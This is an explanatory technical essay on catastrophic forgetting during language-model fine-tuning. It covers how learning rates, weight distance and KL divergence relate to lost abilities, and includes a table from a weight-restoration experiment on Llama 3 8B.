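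Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the growing sensitivity to the falling learning rate in pre-training, which lets a model settle in more steeply curved regions of the loss. Consistent with this, *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models whose learning rate never fell often did as well or better after fine-tuning, despite worse results before it. The final learning rate alone can't explain the sensitivity, because it was zero for all of Springer and colleagues' small models. But their longer runs also spent more steps at low rates, so those experiments don't separate the effect of longer training from that of low learning rates.

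### Undoing part of a fine-tuning update

The training data can matter as much as the distance. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama models on short factual questions, such as where a person was born. They sorted the training facts by how often the base model completed them correctly, then tested each fine-tuned model on other facts.

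Ye and colleagues report that models trained on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse than models trained on 240. The largest gap, 13.69 points, seems to be between a model trained on 1,920 facts that the base model didn't know and one trained on 240 facts that it half knew. When both training sets contained only unknown facts, the drop was 8.86 points. The table gives accuracy for Llama 3 8B in a related experiment, where they also restored some weights to their pre-trained values.

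| How often the base model knew the training facts | 240 examples | 1,920 examples | 1,920, 20% of weights restored | 1,920, 40% restored | 1,920, 60% restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55.33 | 44.96 | 54.81 | 55.44 | 1.48 |
| Up to 25% | 57.96 | 52.43 | 58.33 | 22.06 | 1.12 |
| 25–50% | 59.32 | 58.80 | 62.21 | 59.97 | 1.62 |
| 50–75% | 59.12 | 57.70 | 58.93 | 6.92 | 0.51 |
| Over 75% | 53.97 | 55.22 | 58.66 | 56.50 | 0.60 |

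Training on more examples did the most harm when the facts were new to the model, and it helped slightly when the model already knew them well. Weight distance would be a poor predictor of this difference. All five models in the second column of scores trained for 240 steps with the same learning-rate schedule, so their weights probably moved about equally far, but their accuracy ranged from 45% to 59%. KL divergence was a better predictor, rising most in the models trained on unfamiliar facts, which also lost the most accuracy on facts the base model knew well.

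Restoring 20% of the weights improved all five models trained on 1,920 examples. The model trained on unknown facts gained 9.85 points, which brought it close to the accuracy it would have had with 240 examples. Some models also did better on their training questions, so part of the update was not helping them learn those answers.

Ye and colleagues conclude that up to 90% of the updates were unnecessary, but that figure is a share of the total relative change, not of the weights. They ranked weights by relative change, |Δᵢ| / |wᵢ|, and restored the highest-ranked ones first. The top 20% of weights accounted for about 92% of the total, largely because dividing by a starting value near zero produces a huge ratio. If the changes were unrelated to the starting values and both followed bell curves, the top 20% would still hold over 90% of the total, but only about 39% of the update's squared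 length. The experiment therefore shows that restoring a fifth of the weights, with perhaps two fifths of the squared length, can be beneficial. Shrinking the whole update to the length left after restoration would help show whether the choice of weights mattered.

Restoring more weights always brings a model closer to its starting point, but accuracy did not keep rising. With 60% restored, all five models scored below 2%, far worse than models that had fewer weights restored and were further from their starting point. This happened even though restoring every weight would give back the base model, which had learned many of the tested facts. The partly restored models may have lost the question-and-answer format learned in fine-tuning, or the old and new weights may have worked badly together.

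### When distance is a useful warning

Weight distance is most useful as a warning of forgetting when the model, starting checkpoint, data and training method stay the same and only the learning rate or number of steps changes. In the fixed-rate experiments by Springer and colleagues, higher learning rates moved the weights further from a given checkpoint and raised perplexity on web text more.

Rofin and colleagues found a similar pattern in four models with about a billion weights each. At the same fine-tuning loss, models trained with higher learning rates had lost more of their general abilities. One possible reason is that a higher learning rate may move the weights further for the same progress. Under the random-step estimate, multiplying the learning rate by four and dividing the number of steps by four doubles the random distance but leaves the sum of the learning rates unchanged.

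A developer could fine-tune one checkpoint at several learning rates and record how far the weights move and how the model scores on tests of its earlier abilities. These results could be used to set a distance beyond which later runs with the same recipe would be worth checking for forgetting. That threshold would not apply to a checkpoint with more pre-training, where the same distance can do more harm. It also would not apply to preference training or reinforcement learning, whose small updates can have hundreds or thousands of times as much effect per unit of distance as those of supervised fine-tuning.

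Even where weight distance predicts forgetting fairly well, it can't be used to tell which abilities are at risk. In the 27 runs by Davion and Rui, scores fell by as much as 8.3 points on IFEval and 6.1 on HumanEval, but a developer who tested only general knowledge would have missed nearly all of the forgetting, because MMLU scores never changed by more than 0.21 points.
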